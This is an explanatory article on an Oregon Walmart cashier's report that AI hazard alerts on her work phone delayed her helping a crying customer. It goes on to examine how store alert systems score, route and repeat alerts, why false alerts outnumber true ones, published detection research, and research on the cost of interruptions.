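# The Oregon Walmart cashier and the AI safety alerts: what she reported and how such alerts work

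## The cashier's account and how far it is confirmed

In late November 2026, a Walmart cashier in Oregon complained that safety alerts from an artificial intelligence (AI) system had kept her from promptly helping a customer who was crying and needed a pregnancy test. She said she received up to 15 of these alerts in a shift. Each alert is a message telling a store worker to check or deal with a possible danger. The alerts are unrelated to the research field called AI safety, which is about keeping AI systems from doing harm.

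Walmart is the largest private-sector employer in the United States, according to SightsIn Plus' *Walmart Claims Human Workers Will Always Overrule Retail AI* (2026). A cashier there scans goods, takes payment and answers customers' questions. Some stores also have a self-checkout host, who watches a group of machines, clears their errors and helps shoppers who get stuck. Both jobs normally involve interruptions. The Oregon complaint goes beyond these because it is about a software message getting in the way of a customer in distress.

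In a shop, "AI" often means software that recognises objects or events in data from cameras, sensors or tills, rather than a chatbot. Retail Gazette's *Walmart tries to persuade staff AI will ‘improve jobs, not replace them’* reports that Walmart managers have pointed to self-checkout systems that identify loose produce without bar codes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes a 2020 HuffPost article on an AI-based system for deterring theft at self-checkout, which Walmart had begun to install about three years earlier. Neither example is evidence of what set off the alerts in Oregon.

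### Stopped, prevented or delayed

The only known report of the incident is *Walmart Cashier Says AI Safety Alerts Stopped Her From Helping*, by Terence Repelente, which IBTimes UK published on 27 November 2026. It is unclear from the headline whether the customer wanted help finding a product or paying for it.

IBTimes UK wrote in its headline that the alerts "stopped" her from helping, used "prevent" in its opening sentence, and wrote in the article's summary that the alerts "delayed assistance to a distressed customer". "Delayed" implies that the customer eventually got help, from this cashier or someone else, whereas "stopped" and "prevent" leave open the possibility that the customer left with nothing. All three verbs are the outlet's paraphrase, not quotations from her, so they don't show which one she would choose. Each implies that she could not help promptly, but they don't establish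 that the customer never got the test.

The account also doesn't explain how a phone alert would keep a cashier from a customer. There may be a rule that alerts come first, the cashier may worry about a reprimand, or reading the alert may simply take time. A complaint about such a rule would be about company policy, while a complaint about the reading time would be about distraction and would need a different remedy.

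In a photo caption, IBTimes UK wrote that Walmart "reportedly" sends the alerts to employees' work phones, the handheld devices on which staff receive tasks and messages. The caption describes Walmart in general, so the cashier probably received the alerts on a work phone, but this is not certain.

"Up to 15" is a maximum, not an average. A worker who usually gets four alerts and occasionally gets 15 could say the same thing. Spread evenly over an eight-hour shift, 15 alerts would come to one every 32 minutes, though they may well arrive in bunches. The count also doesn't measure the time lost. Fifteen alerts take two and a half minutes at ten seconds each, or 45 minutes at three minutes each. The figure describes her shifts in general, not the day the customer came in, when a single alert at the wrong moment would have been enough.

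### The advocates and the company

IBTimes UK reported that labour advocates responded by calling for greater human oversight, which means giving people real power to check, delay, overrule or switch off automated requests. This broad demand could mean letting a cashier put off an alert while she finishes with a customer, or having a manager look at alerts before they go out. The article's summary uses the phrase "worker oversight", which is even less clear because it can mean workers overseeing software or software overseeing workers.

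United for Respect, a labour group that sponsored a shareholder proposal at Walmart, had earlier called on the company to publish more detail on how AI affects workers, Retail Gazette reported. That demand concerned the whole company and was not a comment on the cashier.

In June 2026, at Walmart's annual Associates Week gathering, executives told thousands of employees that AI was there to amplify human abilities, not to replace workers. SightsIn Plus summarized the company's position in a headline saying that human workers would always overrule retail AI. The executives were addressing worries about jobs, more than five months before IBTimes UK published the cashier's account, so they were not responding to her. Her complaint is still awkward for the company if the claim in the headline covers safety alerts on a work phone.

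Three days after her story appeared, PYMNTS's *Retail AI Becomes a Bargaining Issue as it Reshapes Store Work* (2026) described AI as changing how retailers hire, schedule, monitor and discipline their staff. This may help explain why one cashier's trouble with her alerts made the news, but an industry trend does not make her account of what happened in one store any more or less likely to be true.

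### What is unconfirmed

Nothing in the cashier's account is implausible, but it is one person's account, and no independent confirmation of it is known. No known outside record ties the incident to a particular branch, and the photograph with the article shows a different Walmart.

The name of the system and the kind of danger its alerts concerned are also unconfirmed. Without knowing what the alert was for, nobody can judge whether it should have waited. A fire warning, for example, would be more urgent than a routine check.

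The system's logs would probably settle more than any other document, but they are not public. If they record times, they would show how many alerts she received that day and in an ordinary week, and whether one arrived while the customer was waiting. They would not show what happened between her and the customer. Confirming that would take a second witness, either the customer or a colleague who was nearby, and none is publicly known. A colleague who did not see the incident could still support the other half of her complaint, about the number of alerts in a shift. How long the customer waited and who, if anyone, helped in the end are also unconfirmed.

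## How a store system turns an event into an alert on a worker's phone

The name of the system behind the Oregon alerts is not public, but most store alert systems follow roughly the same steps. A device records something, software scores the recording, and a series of rules turns a high score into a message for a particular worker.

In this invented example, a shopper drops a bottle of apple juice at 4:10 p.m. in the aisle nearest the tills, under a ceiling camera. The times, scores and settings below are also invented, and there is no evidence that the cashier's alerts concerned spills.

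### From the camera to the threshold

The camera films the aisle and sends its pictures to a computer, either in the store or in a data centre. This step can fail before any AI is involved. A cardboard display may hide part of the floor, sunlight may wash out the picture, or the camera may have lost its network connection overnight. Detecting other hazards requires other devices, such as a temperature sensor in a freezer, a contact switch on a fire door, or the till, which records every bar code.

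A detector then examines the pictures, perhaps one every second. It is typically a neural network, a program trained on thousands of images labelled "spill" or "no spill". It gives each new picture a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for scenes that more closely resemble the spills it was trained on. Unless the developers have checked the scores against real floors and adjusted them to match, a score of 0.86 does not necessarily mean that 86 out of 100 such scenes contain a spill. Apple juice is hard to detect because it is nearly transparent and a polished floor already reflects the lights. A freshly mopped patch can look much the same.

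The software compares the score with this store's threshold of 0.80. Just after the bottle breaks, the shopper is standing in the way and the score is only 0.55, so the software sends no alert. She steps back and the score rises to 0.86. Many systems would still wait, because the shadow of a passing trolley can push the score for a single picture over the threshold. A common precaution is to require a high score for several seconds in a row, say five. This prevents most false alerts from shadows but delays the alert by five seconds, which matters little for spilled juice. Lowering the threshold would catch fainter puddles, but it would also send workers to check more dry floors.

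For a blocked fire exit, how long the system waits before sending an alert matters more than the score. A pallet is easy to recognise, but staff wheel pallets past exits all day, so immediate alerts would be a nuisance. Waiting an hour would leave people without a way out for that time.

### Choosing the urgency and the recipient

After five seconds of high scores, the software creates an alert and a rule sets its urgency. The simplest rule gives each type of event a fixed level, with fire at the top, spills below it and a faulty freezer lower still. A more detailed rule might raise the level of a spill in a crowded aisle. Either rule can set the wrong level because it lacks context, for example when a colleague has already gone to fetch a mop for a spill. Designers who fear missing something may also put nearly every event at the top level, and then the level no longer helps a worker decide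 what to do first.

Another rule determines who receives the alert, usually by role, location or availability. A rule based on role would send the juice alert to a maintenance worker, who may be at the far end of the building. A rule based on location would send it to the nearest phone, which in this aisle probably belongs to a cashier.

Availability is the hardest of these to establish, because the software has to infer it from other data. It may count anyone who has clocked in and is not on a break. It could also check whether a sale is in progress at the till. But a cashier may have just finished a sale when a customer who isn't buying anything comes up in tears and asks for help. The till data would then show the cashier as idle and a few metres from a hazard, so the rule would select her to respond. If the Oregon alerts worked like this, the conflict the Walmart cashier described could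 have arisen even if every part of the system worked as designed.

Fortt Knox's *Walmart's AI Platform Strategy*, a newsletter summary, describes how Hari Vasudev, the chief technology officer of Walmart's US business, wants software to route tasks to associates, Walmart's word for employees. The software would show each associate the "next best action" based on role, permissions and real-time location, so that each task reaches the right associate at the right moment. Those three inputs don't show whether the associate is in the middle of helping someone.

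A store can avoid choosing who gets the alert by sending it to everybody. Someone will probably see it sooner, but the alert could interrupt ten workers, for example, about a puddle that only one needs to clean up. Several workers may go, or none may go because each assumes that someone else has.

### The signal, the response and the repeats

The cashier's phone vibrates and shows a message. She can judge an alert that reads "possible liquid, aisle 14" and includes a picture in a couple of seconds, but if the message only names an area to check, she has to open an app or walk over to find out whether it matters. If the phone is on silent or has poor reception, she sees the alert late or not at all.

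She can now confirm the alert and deal with the juice, mark the alert as false, pass it to someone else or leave it unanswered. The system's record depends on which buttons its designers gave her. If there is no button for "I'm with a customer", the record looks the same whether a cashier chose to finish helping someone first or never felt the phone vibrate. That matters if managers use such records to judge workers.

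If there is no response, a timer repeats the alert, here every two minutes. After ten minutes the system passes it up to a team lead, a step known as escalation. Both rules make sense for a real hazard, since an alert that disappears when one person misses it is not much protection. But repeats add up quickly. If *T* minutes pass before somebody confirms, and the alert repeats every *r* minutes, one event produces

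1 + *T*/*r* alerts, with *T*/*r* rounded down.

If an alert repeats every two minutes and someone confirms it after seven, one spilled bottle of juice produces four alerts. If a second camera covers the same spot and the software treats its report as a separate event, the same spill produces eight. Two such spills could send 16 messages to one phone, more than the Oregon cashier said she received in a shift. Her "up to 15" alerts therefore may not mean 15 separate hazards, and changing the repeat timer might reduce the number without changing the detector.

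Software can merge duplicates by treating alerts of the same type from the same area within a set period as one event. If that period is too short, duplicates still get through, but if it is too long, a second bottle that breaks nearby an hour later may not trigger an alert.

If a colleague mops up the juice without closing the alert on a phone, the timer keeps running even though the floor is clean. The system could close the alert automatically once the score falls below 0.80, but the score would also fall if a shopper stood in front of the puddle.

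### What Walmart has published about its tools for staff

Walmart has described several AI tools for its stores, most of which have little to do with safety. In May 2025, Walmart (2025) wrote that it was exploring "agentic systems" for store associates' tasks. An AI agent is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

On 24 June, Walmart (2025) announced a set of tools in its store workers' app, including one that ranks and recommends tasks. Walmart introduced this tool for overnight stocking and was testing it on other shifts in selected stores. Team leads and store managers estimated that it had cut the time team leads spent planning a shift from 90 minutes to 30. Overnight stockers rarely have a customer waiting, but on a day shift the recommended tasks might constantly compete with customers for a worker's attention.

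The same announcement covered live translation in 44 languages and an upgrade to a question-and-answer assistant that more than 900,000 workers used each week. The upgrade was to turn long process guides into step-by-step instructions. Workers start these conversations when they need something, whereas alerts arrive unprompted. The announcement did not mention safety alerts.

A month later, Walmart's *Retail, Rewired* (2025) described an alert that follows much of the chain above. At a store in Somerset, Kentucky, a technician named Troy gets a phone message that a refrigerated case is likely to fail, although nothing looks wrong with it. The warning comes from the store's digital twin, a virtual copy of the building and its equipment that updates as conditions change. The software predicts the failure up to two weeks ahead, creates a work order and sends it to Troy. The order comes with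 a visual model showing what is in the case, how it is wired, when it was installed and which parts he needs.

This is a good alert by most standards. It goes to the person responsible for the repair, includes the information he needs and gives him days to schedule the work. But Walmart's account is promotional and doesn't include a figure for how often the system predicts failures that would not have happened. That rate would be hard to measure, because once Troy replaces a part, nobody can find out whether the old one would have lasted.

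Walmart credits digital twins with cutting emergency alerts by 30% in a year, according to Digital Watch's *Walmart rolls out AI agents to transform shopping and operations*. Staff could still receive more messages overall if the system also sends early warnings. For example, if a store went from 100 emergency alerts to 70 but gained 50 early warnings, its staff would receive 120 messages instead of 100, although the work from the early warnings would be easier to schedule.

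Walmart also announced four broad AI agents in July 2025, including one for employees. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was showing off agents for mundane and repetitive tasks, including those of store workers. The employee agent seems designed more for personnel matters than for safety. eWeek's *Walmart’s Simplifying Shopping & Operations With AI ‘Super Agents’* reported that it would do things like replace lost discount cards and answer questions about benefits, and that it was expected in 2026.

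Some of Walmart's newer technology avoids interrupting anyone. Digital shelf labels, which Retail Brew reported were in more than 2,300 stores, let staff change all the prices at once while the store is closed. A Walmart representative told reporters that associates no longer had to run around changing prices while customers were shopping. A puddle needs attention sooner than a price change, but the labels do show Walmart timing a task with customers in mind.

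Modern Retail's *AI Strategies* (2026) described an agent that trains staff in the fresh-food departments and bakeries. For example, a worker can photograph a decorated cake and get feedback based on Walmart's guidance. Lorraine Stomski, Walmart's chief talent officer, said more generally that AI would help associates "interface with our customers and members". The Oregon cashier complained that AI had instead made it harder to deal with customers.

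A more relevant tool was in the news that August. Walmart workers told Business Insider about a new AI agent that monitors store safety using data from security cameras and sensors, according to a summary by Smith (2026) in *AI in Retail*. The agent can send many safety alerts, and workers often have to correct its information or supply missing context. Some workers found it confusing.

Explaining to the software that the shiny patch in aisle 14 is a reflection takes a worker longer than dismissing the alert. The extra work may be worthwhile if the developers use these corrections to improve the detector, and Smith described the agent as still learning to interpret its data.

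Smith also reported that workers receive tasks and targets from an AI assistant in the MyWalmart app. The assistant does not account well for jobs that vary in length, such as checking expiry dates while stocking a shelf. A worker could therefore have a timed task and a safety alert at the same time, and it is unclear whether the expected time for the task would change.

He described the app as running on a personal device, but IBTimes UK referred to work phones. Both could be right if some staff use their own phones and others use the company's. The difference matters because a worker can usually silence her own phone, while an employer can lock the settings on a phone it has issued.

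### Which systems could fit the cashier's description

The store-safety agent that Smith described is by far the closest match. It uses AI, sends many safety messages to store workers, and was in use about three months before the cashier's story appeared. A cashier would also be a natural recipient if the alerts go to whoever is nearest, because tills tend to be near the entrance, where customers track in water during Oregon's rainy November.

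But the match does not establish that the cashier's alerts came from the agent Smith described. He did not say which dangers the agent looks for, which stores have it or whether cashiers receive its alerts. He gave no figure for his "high number", so nobody can compare it with 15 a shift. The two reports also may not be independent, because the cashier could conceivably have been one of the workers Business Insider interviewed. In that case, the August report would be partly her own complaint and could not corroborate it.

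The digital twin is a much weaker candidate. Its refrigeration alerts go to a technician, and a cashier would hardly need to leave a customer over a warning that comes days ahead. A freezer that had already failed would be more urgent, but dealing with it would still be an odd job to give a cashier.

Alerts about recalled goods fit the cashier's workplace better. In a TikTok video that Best Life reported on, a former employee said that a "call for help" message at self-checkout can mean that a shopper has scanned a recalled item. Such an alert is about safety, and a worker has to clear it by scanning or typing in an identification number to authorise the purchase. However, it appears on the checkout screen, and the software can produce it without AI by looking up a bar code in a list. Fifteen recalled items in one cashier's shift would also be a lot. The source is weak, and Walmart's recalls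 page describes blocking such items from sale, which is hard to reconcile with a worker authorising the purchase.

The alerts could also be about threats from people. RetailWire's *Some Walmart Workers Are Reportedly Strapping on Body Cameras* (2024) reported that staff at some US stores were wearing cameras, apparently for their own safety, but a body camera can record events without alerting anybody. A Walmart spokesperson said that the company does not discuss the specifics of its security measures, so it could have a threat detector that it has never described. However, a store is unlikely to face 15 real threats in one shift, so a detector that produced that many alerts would probably be wrong most of the time.

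Neither the June 2025 announcement nor *Retail, Rewired* mentions detecting spills or blocked exits. Both are common shop hazards that a camera could detect, so the safety agent may well cover them, but that is a guess. Everseen's missed-scan software, the subject of Fox Business' *Walmart says employee complaints about AI technology are a non-issue*, does alert staff, but it checks for unpaid goods, which few people would call a safety matter.

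Checkout alerts of that kind are easier to describe than a general safety agent. Fortune (2023) reported that Kroger, another large American grocer, had installed AI at most of its stores to trigger an alert when something is amiss at self-checkout, such as a shopper failing to scan an item. Each alert concerns a specific event at a specific place, and a self-checkout host is already a few steps away to help the shopper. Such a system can also show the message to the shopper first and call the host only if the shopper does not fix the mistake, which would interrupt the host less often.

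No customer at a screen can fix a puddle or a blocked exit, and the problem may be far from the nearest worker's post. A store-wide safety system therefore depends much more on the rule that decides which worker gets each alert. A cashier who follows an alert may have to leave her till and any customers there.

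## Why many alerts can be false even when the detector is accurate

Real hazards are rare in a shop, and many harmless scenes look like them, so even a detector that seldom makes a mistake can send a worker many more false alerts than true ones.

### From error rates to precision

Sensitivity is the share of real events for which a detector sends an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless situations for which it sends one. Precision is the share of alerts triggered by real events. Workers mostly notice precision because they see the alerts, not the thousands of scenes that triggered none.

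Precision depends on the other two figures and on how common real events are. Suppose that cameras record *N* scenes and that a fraction *p* of them contain a real event. With sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the detector sends *Nps* true alerts and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* false ones. *N* cancels out, which leaves

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In an invented example, a store's cameras record 10,000 scenes a day, and 5 of them contain a real hazard. The detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. On an average day, it catches 4.75 of the 5 hazards but sends about 50 false alerts from the 9,995 harmless scenes. Its precision is therefore about 9%, which means about 91% of its alerts are false.

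This detector still classifies 99.5% of scenes correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure. But software that never sent an alert would classify 99.95% of scenes correctly while missing every hazard.

Raising the detector's sensitivity to 100% would catch only one more hazard every four days and leave its precision near 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 5 false alerts a day and raise precision to about 49%. Precision also depends on how common hazards are. If rain left 50 wet patches instead of 5, the original detector would also reach a precision of about 49%.

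### Where to set the threshold

The quickest way to reduce false alerts is to raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss real hazards with low scores. Suppose a threshold that cuts the false-positive rate to 0.05% also lowers sensitivity to 70%. A better detector, perhaps one trained on pictures of the store's own floors, might reach the same false-positive rate and keep its sensitivity at 95%.

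| Invented setting | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Hazards missed a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 4.75 | 50 | 0.25 | 9% |
| Same detector, higher threshold | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 41% |
| Better detector | 4.75 | 5 | 0.25 | 49% |

The better detector is plainly an improvement. Whether the higher threshold is one depends on what missed hazards and interruptions cost. Let *L* be the average loss from a missed event, *c* the cost of interrupting a worker, and *q* the probability that a particular scene contains a real event. Sending no alert costs *qL* on average. Sending one costs *c*, whether or not the event is real. Alerting therefore pays when *qL* is greater than *c*, or

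*q* > *c*/*L*.

This assumes that the worker always arrives in time to prevent the loss. If she does so only half the time, the probability has to be twice as high for an alert to be worthwhile.

*L*, the average loss from a missed puddle, would be $2,000 if one missed puddle in 50 led to a $100,000 claim and the rest led to none. Then, if an interruption costs $2, about what a store pays a worker for a few minutes, an alert is worth sending when the probability of a puddle is above 0.1%. If an interruption costs $20, the probability has to exceed 1%.

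A waiting customer could easily account for the difference between $2 and $20, since she may abandon a purchase or stop coming to the store. Suppose that 100 scenes in a day have probabilities between 0.1% and 1%, with an average of 0.4%. A store that counts only wages would send all 100 alerts, expecting to spend $200 to prevent $800 in losses. If each interruption actually costs $20, the store is spending $2,000 to prevent those losses. A store that included the customer in *c* would send none of the alerts. It is easy to leave her out because her wait doesn't appear on the payroll or in an insurance claim.

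A detector with low precision may still be sending a reasonable number of alerts. Even at $20 per interruption, the original detector's alerts cost about $1,100 a day and prevent $9,500 in losses. Raising its threshold would save about $925 in interruptions but add $2,500 in losses from missed hazards. A store could reasonably accept ten false alerts for every real one if workers keep responding to them, but they become less likely to do so as false alerts pile up.

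The cost of an interruption also varies from moment to moment. It may be $2 for someone stocking shelves alone and well over $20 for a cashier with a crying customer. In the cashier's case, it would usually be better to send the alert to someone else than to raise the threshold for the whole store.

### Falls and the store's legal duty

A shop in the United States has a legal duty to take reasonable care to keep its premises safe for customers. Broadly, a shopper who slips can win damages if the staff caused the hazard, or if they knew about it and didn't deal with it in reasonable time. She can also win if the hazard had been there so long that reasonable inspections would have found it, which lawyers call constructive notice. But a customer who slips on a grape that another shopper dropped ten seconds earlier will usually lose. The details vary by state, though Oregon's courts apply much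 the same test to spills.

Employers have a separate duty to their workers under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Federal rules under that law require them to keep workroom floors clean and, as far as feasible, dry.

Without an AI detector, the two sides in such cases may have to argue about how long a puddle was on the floor. A detector's log may show when the system spotted the puddle and how long someone took to arrive. A fast response would help the store, but if nobody answered the alert, the injured shopper's lawyer could argue that the store already knew about the puddle. This gives managers a reason to insist that somebody answer every alert, even if most are false.

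US retail employers recorded 319,600 work-related injuries and illnesses of all kinds in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2018, the Bureau attributed 34,190 of the retail injuries and illnesses that kept workers off the job, about 27%, to falls, slips and trips, and only 160 to fires and explosions. Fire alerts can therefore be mostly false and still worth sending, because *L* is so large for a fire.

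These figures include falls unrelated to wet floors, such as those from stockroom ladders, and leave out shoppers. There seems to be no official national count of falls by shoppers. *10 Leading Causes of Nonfatal Emergency Department Visits, United States*, from the CDC, the federal public health agency, sorts 2023 visits by cause and age, but not by whether the person fell in a shop. It is also unclear how many falls AI alerts have prevented, so any value of *L* for a store is partly a guess.

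### Measured error rates

The false-positive rates in the invented example, 0.5% and 0.05%, are low compared with what researchers have been able to demonstrate for shops.

The best published results are for detecting spills. Yeghiyan, Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting spills using thermal imaging, pretrained deep learning models*, used a robot to take 4,000 pictures of floors in two rooms, half of them showing spilled water, Coke or juice. Half the pictures came from a colour camera and half from a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light. Their best neural network classified every thermal test picture correctly. With colour pictures, the accuracy was 98.84%.

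A detector can get a perfect score on a small test and still make rare mistakes. Yeghiyan and colleagues set aside a tenth of their pictures for testing, which would be about 200 thermal pictures, half of them of dry floors. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes in 100 attempts could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 3%. At that rate, 10,000 scenes a day would produce about 300 false alerts. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 dry-floor pictures without a mistake.

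The test conditions were also easier than those in a shop, because there was no foot traffic and the researchers kept heat sources away. They warn that heaters, patches of sunlight and warm machinery can cause false positives, and that a liquid at the same temperature as the floor can be invisible in a thermal picture. Juice from an unrefrigerated shelf would start out close to the floor's temperature. A version that used thermal and colour pictures side by side scored 100% on the stored test pictures but only 60% in a live demonstration.

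Research on shoplifting allows a more direct comparison between acted and real events. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (Yao, Rashvand and colleagues, 2026) used footage from six cameras in a US store. Software reduced each person to a moving stick figure. The detectors learned what normal shopping looks like and flagged departures from it. Researchers acted out 898 thefts in the store, and its security team supplied footage of 53 real thefts from two years of recordings.

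The researchers measured how often a detector gives a higher score to a theft than to normal shopping. On this measure, called AUC-ROC, 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than chance. One detector reached about 88 on the acted thefts but only 61 on the real ones. Training it on nearly 20 million frames of normal shopping from the store raised the figure for real thefts only to 63. Retraining the detectors once or twice a day improved the results in 91.6% of comparisons.

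Yao and colleagues also compared two methods of choosing the threshold. The first, a common one, balances sensitivity and precision. The second also accounts for the false-positive rate, and it did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. When they recalculated the threshold after every retraining, the false-positive rate fluctuated considerably. In a shop, that could mean few alerts on one shift and many on the next, with no change in the number of thefts. Neither method assigns a value to the harm of interrupting staff, so a store would still have to work out *c* for itself.

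*Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) describes a two-stage check meant to reduce false alerts. Inexpensive software monitors all shoppers and flags those who linger and, for example, move a hand towards their body. It then sends a short series of pictures to a vision-language model, a large AI model that can interpret images and describe them in words.

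Yagersew tested the second stage alone on 169 acted clips. It caught 51 of 86 thefts, a sensitivity of 59.3%, and wrongly flagged 6 of 83 innocent clips, a false-positive rate of 7.2%. So 51 of its 57 alerts were correct, a precision of 89.5%. Yagersew attributes the missed thefts to sampling only five frames from each clip and expects higher sensitivity in live use.

The precision would be very hard to reproduce in a shop, because just over half the test clips showed thefts. If only 1 clip in 100 did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%. The first stage should raise the share of thefts among the clips that reach the model, but Yagersew has not yet measured by how much. Yagersew estimates that a store with four cameras would send the model 10 to 60 clips an hour. If almost all of those clips showed innocent shoppers, a false-positive rate of 7.2% would produce roughly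 one to four false alerts an hour. Because the test included only 83 innocent clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 15%. Newer models may already do better, and a store can switch to one by changing two settings.

A detector that works well in one store may also work poorly in another. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested detectors of unusual events on footage of walkways and campuses. The detectors averaged 70 on the scale that Yao and colleagues used when tested on the scenes they had been trained on. They averaged 50 on other scenes, which is no better than chance.

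With the threshold set to catch 90% of unusual frames, the detectors typically raised about 32,000 false alarms an hour. Rashidi counted each flagged frame as a separate alarm, at ten frames a second, and a store system would merge most of these. But 32,000 is almost nine in ten of the 36,000 frames in an hour, so merging them would not make the detectors useful. Rashidi chose simple detectors and did not fine-tune the image models behind them, so a commercial system should do much better. A store would still be wise to measure false alerts on its own cameras before sending them to staff.

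None of these studies tested Walmart's software, and the company is not known to have published error rates for its store-safety agent.

### Walmart's missed-scan alerts

The best-documented false alerts at Walmart concern unpaid goods, not safety hazards. HuffPost's *Self-Checkout Headaches May Be Putting Walmart Workers Too Close To Shoppers* (2020) describes a self-checkout system that Walmart bought from Everseen, an Irish company. Cameras track the movements of shoppers and their goods, and software compares them with the items scanned. If something appears to go into a bag without a scan, the system alerts the self-checkout host, who comes over to help. The system was also meant to replace the bagging-area weight sensors, which unexpected items often set off. By February 2020, more than 2,000 Walmart stores had it.

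HuffPost reviewed emails in which corporate employees discussed the system's errors. The system sometimes flagged items that shoppers had scanned properly, so hosts stepped in unnecessarily. During the coronavirus pandemic, this brought hosts close to shoppers when health officials recommended staying six feet apart. "Now it's a health issue," one Walmart employee told HuffPost anonymously. The corporate employees wondered whether to shut the system down, which would have removed a safeguard against theft.

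The threshold rule helps explain why shutting it down could have made sense. Suppose a missed scan costs the store a $10 item and an interruption costs $2. An alert is then worth sending only when the probability of a missed scan is above 20%, a far higher threshold than for the puddle. If the risk of infection raises the cost of an interruption above $10, even a correct alert isn't worth sending.

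Employees at Walmart's head office also complained about missed events. Fox Business reported that they made a video apparently showing the system failing to alert staff when a customer scanned two identical items at once. Their mock thefts totaled $100. Changing the alert threshold could have reduced missed events only by increasing false alerts, or the reverse.

Walmart told HuffPost that, based on the data it had evaluated, it did not consider the system a problem. It said workers had masks and gloves, the kiosks were cleaned regularly, and hosts also had to approach shoppers about things like coupons and debit cards. That last point is fair, but false alerts add to those visits. Walmart spokesman Scott Pope told Fox Business that employees could ask customers to back up a few feet. He also said the company had recently improved the system and that it was the best option for customers.

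Everseen said it was committed to giving shoppers and store workers the best possible experience, but declined to tell HuffPost whether it knew how often its system made mistakes. The emails are good evidence that false alerts happened, but outsiders can't tell how common they were without an error rate from either company.

Seven current and former employees told Insider that the system was very effective at flagging missed scans, according to Best Life's *Walmart Employees Slam "Really Uncomfortable" Self-Checkout Experience*. A Walmart spokeswoman also said that losses from theft and error had fallen in stores that used missed-scan detection, according to Osborne Clarke, a law firm. The system may have contributed to the drop, but so could other measures, since Walmart had spent more than half a billion dollars on deterring crime over three years.

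The praise and the complaints can both be justified. Missed scans are probably much more common than spills, which improves precision. If 2% of self-checkout visits include an unscanned item, a detector with the 95% sensitivity and 0.5% false-positive rate from the earlier example would have a precision of about 80%. In a store with 2,000 visits a day, it would send 38 true alerts and about 10 false ones. A host could reasonably call that very effective and still have about ten awkward conversations a day with shoppers who had done nothing wrong.

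Even correct alerts can be awkward, because Everseen has said that most of the problems its system catches are accidental. Business Insider described a Walmart worker approaching a shopper about one of his three gallons of milk. The shopper's son said the encounter distracted his father so much that he paid for four. If so, he had probably already scanned all three, which would make the alert false.

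Everseen later sued Walmart in Arkansas, claiming that Walmart had stolen its trade secrets. Business Post's *Everseen’s submissions ‘under seal’ in legal action with Walmart* described Walmart as a former client. Everseen announced that the two had settled on confidential terms. Walmart was reportedly developing its own version of the technology by early 2020, but it is unclear whose software its stores use now. Everseen has continued to sell to other retailers. Ohlemeier (2026), in *Everseen Adds UK Retailer to Improve Customer Experience at Self-Checkout*, reported a long-term agreement covering up to 200 stores of the British supermarket chain Morrisons.

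Insider's interviewees described a version of missed-scan detection in which the machine pauses, a light comes on above it and nearby employees get a text message. Fortune reported that Kroger's system gives the shopper a chance to clear the message first, which can make a false alert less disruptive even though the detector is no more accurate.

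## What repeated alerts do to attention and to customer service

An alert takes a worker away from other work, whether it is accurate or a false alarm. The lost time is the easiest part of the disruption to estimate.

### Fifteen alerts in a shift

If each alert took three minutes, the cashier's maximum of 15 alerts would take up about 9% of an eight-hour shift. The figure of 15 comes from her account in IBTimes UK. The shift length and the time per alert are assumptions, with three minutes allowed for reading the message, walking to an aisle and back, and answering on the phone.

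An average of one alert every 32 minutes sounds easy to live with, but it doesn't show how often an alert interrupts a conversation. Assume that alerts arrive at random, so that one is equally likely at any minute and earlier alerts make no difference. In a conversation of *t* minutes, the cashier can then expect 15*t*/480 alerts, and the chance of at least one is

1 − *e*^(−15*t*/480),

where *e* is about 2.718. That comes to 14% for a five-minute conversation and 3% for a one-minute one. Alerts are therefore most likely to hit long conversations, which tend to be with the customers who need the most help. A cashier who had 20 five-minute conversations in a shift could expect an alert during about three of them.

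A customer may also arrive while the cashier is still dealing with an earlier alert. Counting alerts that began up to three minutes before the conversation raises the chance of a delay or an interruption from 14% to 22%. On a shift with only four alerts, the chance would rise from 4% to 6%.

Alerts probably cluster in busy hours, when there are more spills as well as more customers. If 10 of the 15 alerts came in the two busiest hours, the chance of one during a five-minute conversation would be 34% in those hours and 7% in the rest of the shift. A cashier who had half her long conversations in the busy hours would get an alert during about 20% of them, compared with 14% if alerts were spread evenly.

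If the 15 messages were really repeated alerts about five events, with three alerts per event sent two minutes apart, they would interrupt only about 9% of five-minute conversations, but they would interrupt many of those two or three times.

Customers in the queue lose time too. For example, the cashier might leave her till for three minutes just as a customer arrives. If another customer arrives every two minutes and each sale takes 90 seconds, the first customer waits three minutes, the second two and a half, and so on until the sixth waits half a minute. Together, the six wait 10.5 minutes. If each sale took 108 seconds, she would catch up more slowly, and 15 customers would wait a total of 24 minutes. A colleague could prevent most of this waiting by opening a second till.

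### Finding one's place again

After an interruption, a person needs time to work out where she was in a task and what she meant to do next. Psychologists call this time the resumption lag. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) described research by Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University, who interrupted people during a simple seven-step computer task. Even after a five-second interruption, people took longer than normal to complete the next step.

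People may also do the wrong thing when they return to an interrupted task. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a task with seven steps in a fixed order, which they could remember from the word UNRAVEL. Each step required a quick choice about a letter and a digit on the screen. At U, for example, the students decided whether one of the characters was underlined or in italics. About every six steps, a short code appeared, and they had to type it in before continuing.

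The students went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time after interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, compared with 1.8% on the steps that followed. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. Because these shorter interruptions lasted only about as long as a single step, Altmann and colleagues concluded that time alone could not explain why people lost their place.

The interruptions affected only the first step that followed. Students who chose the right step were no more likely than usual to give a wrong answer. After the longer interruptions, students repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one. A cashier who made the same kind of slip might scan an item twice or ask a question the customer had already answered.

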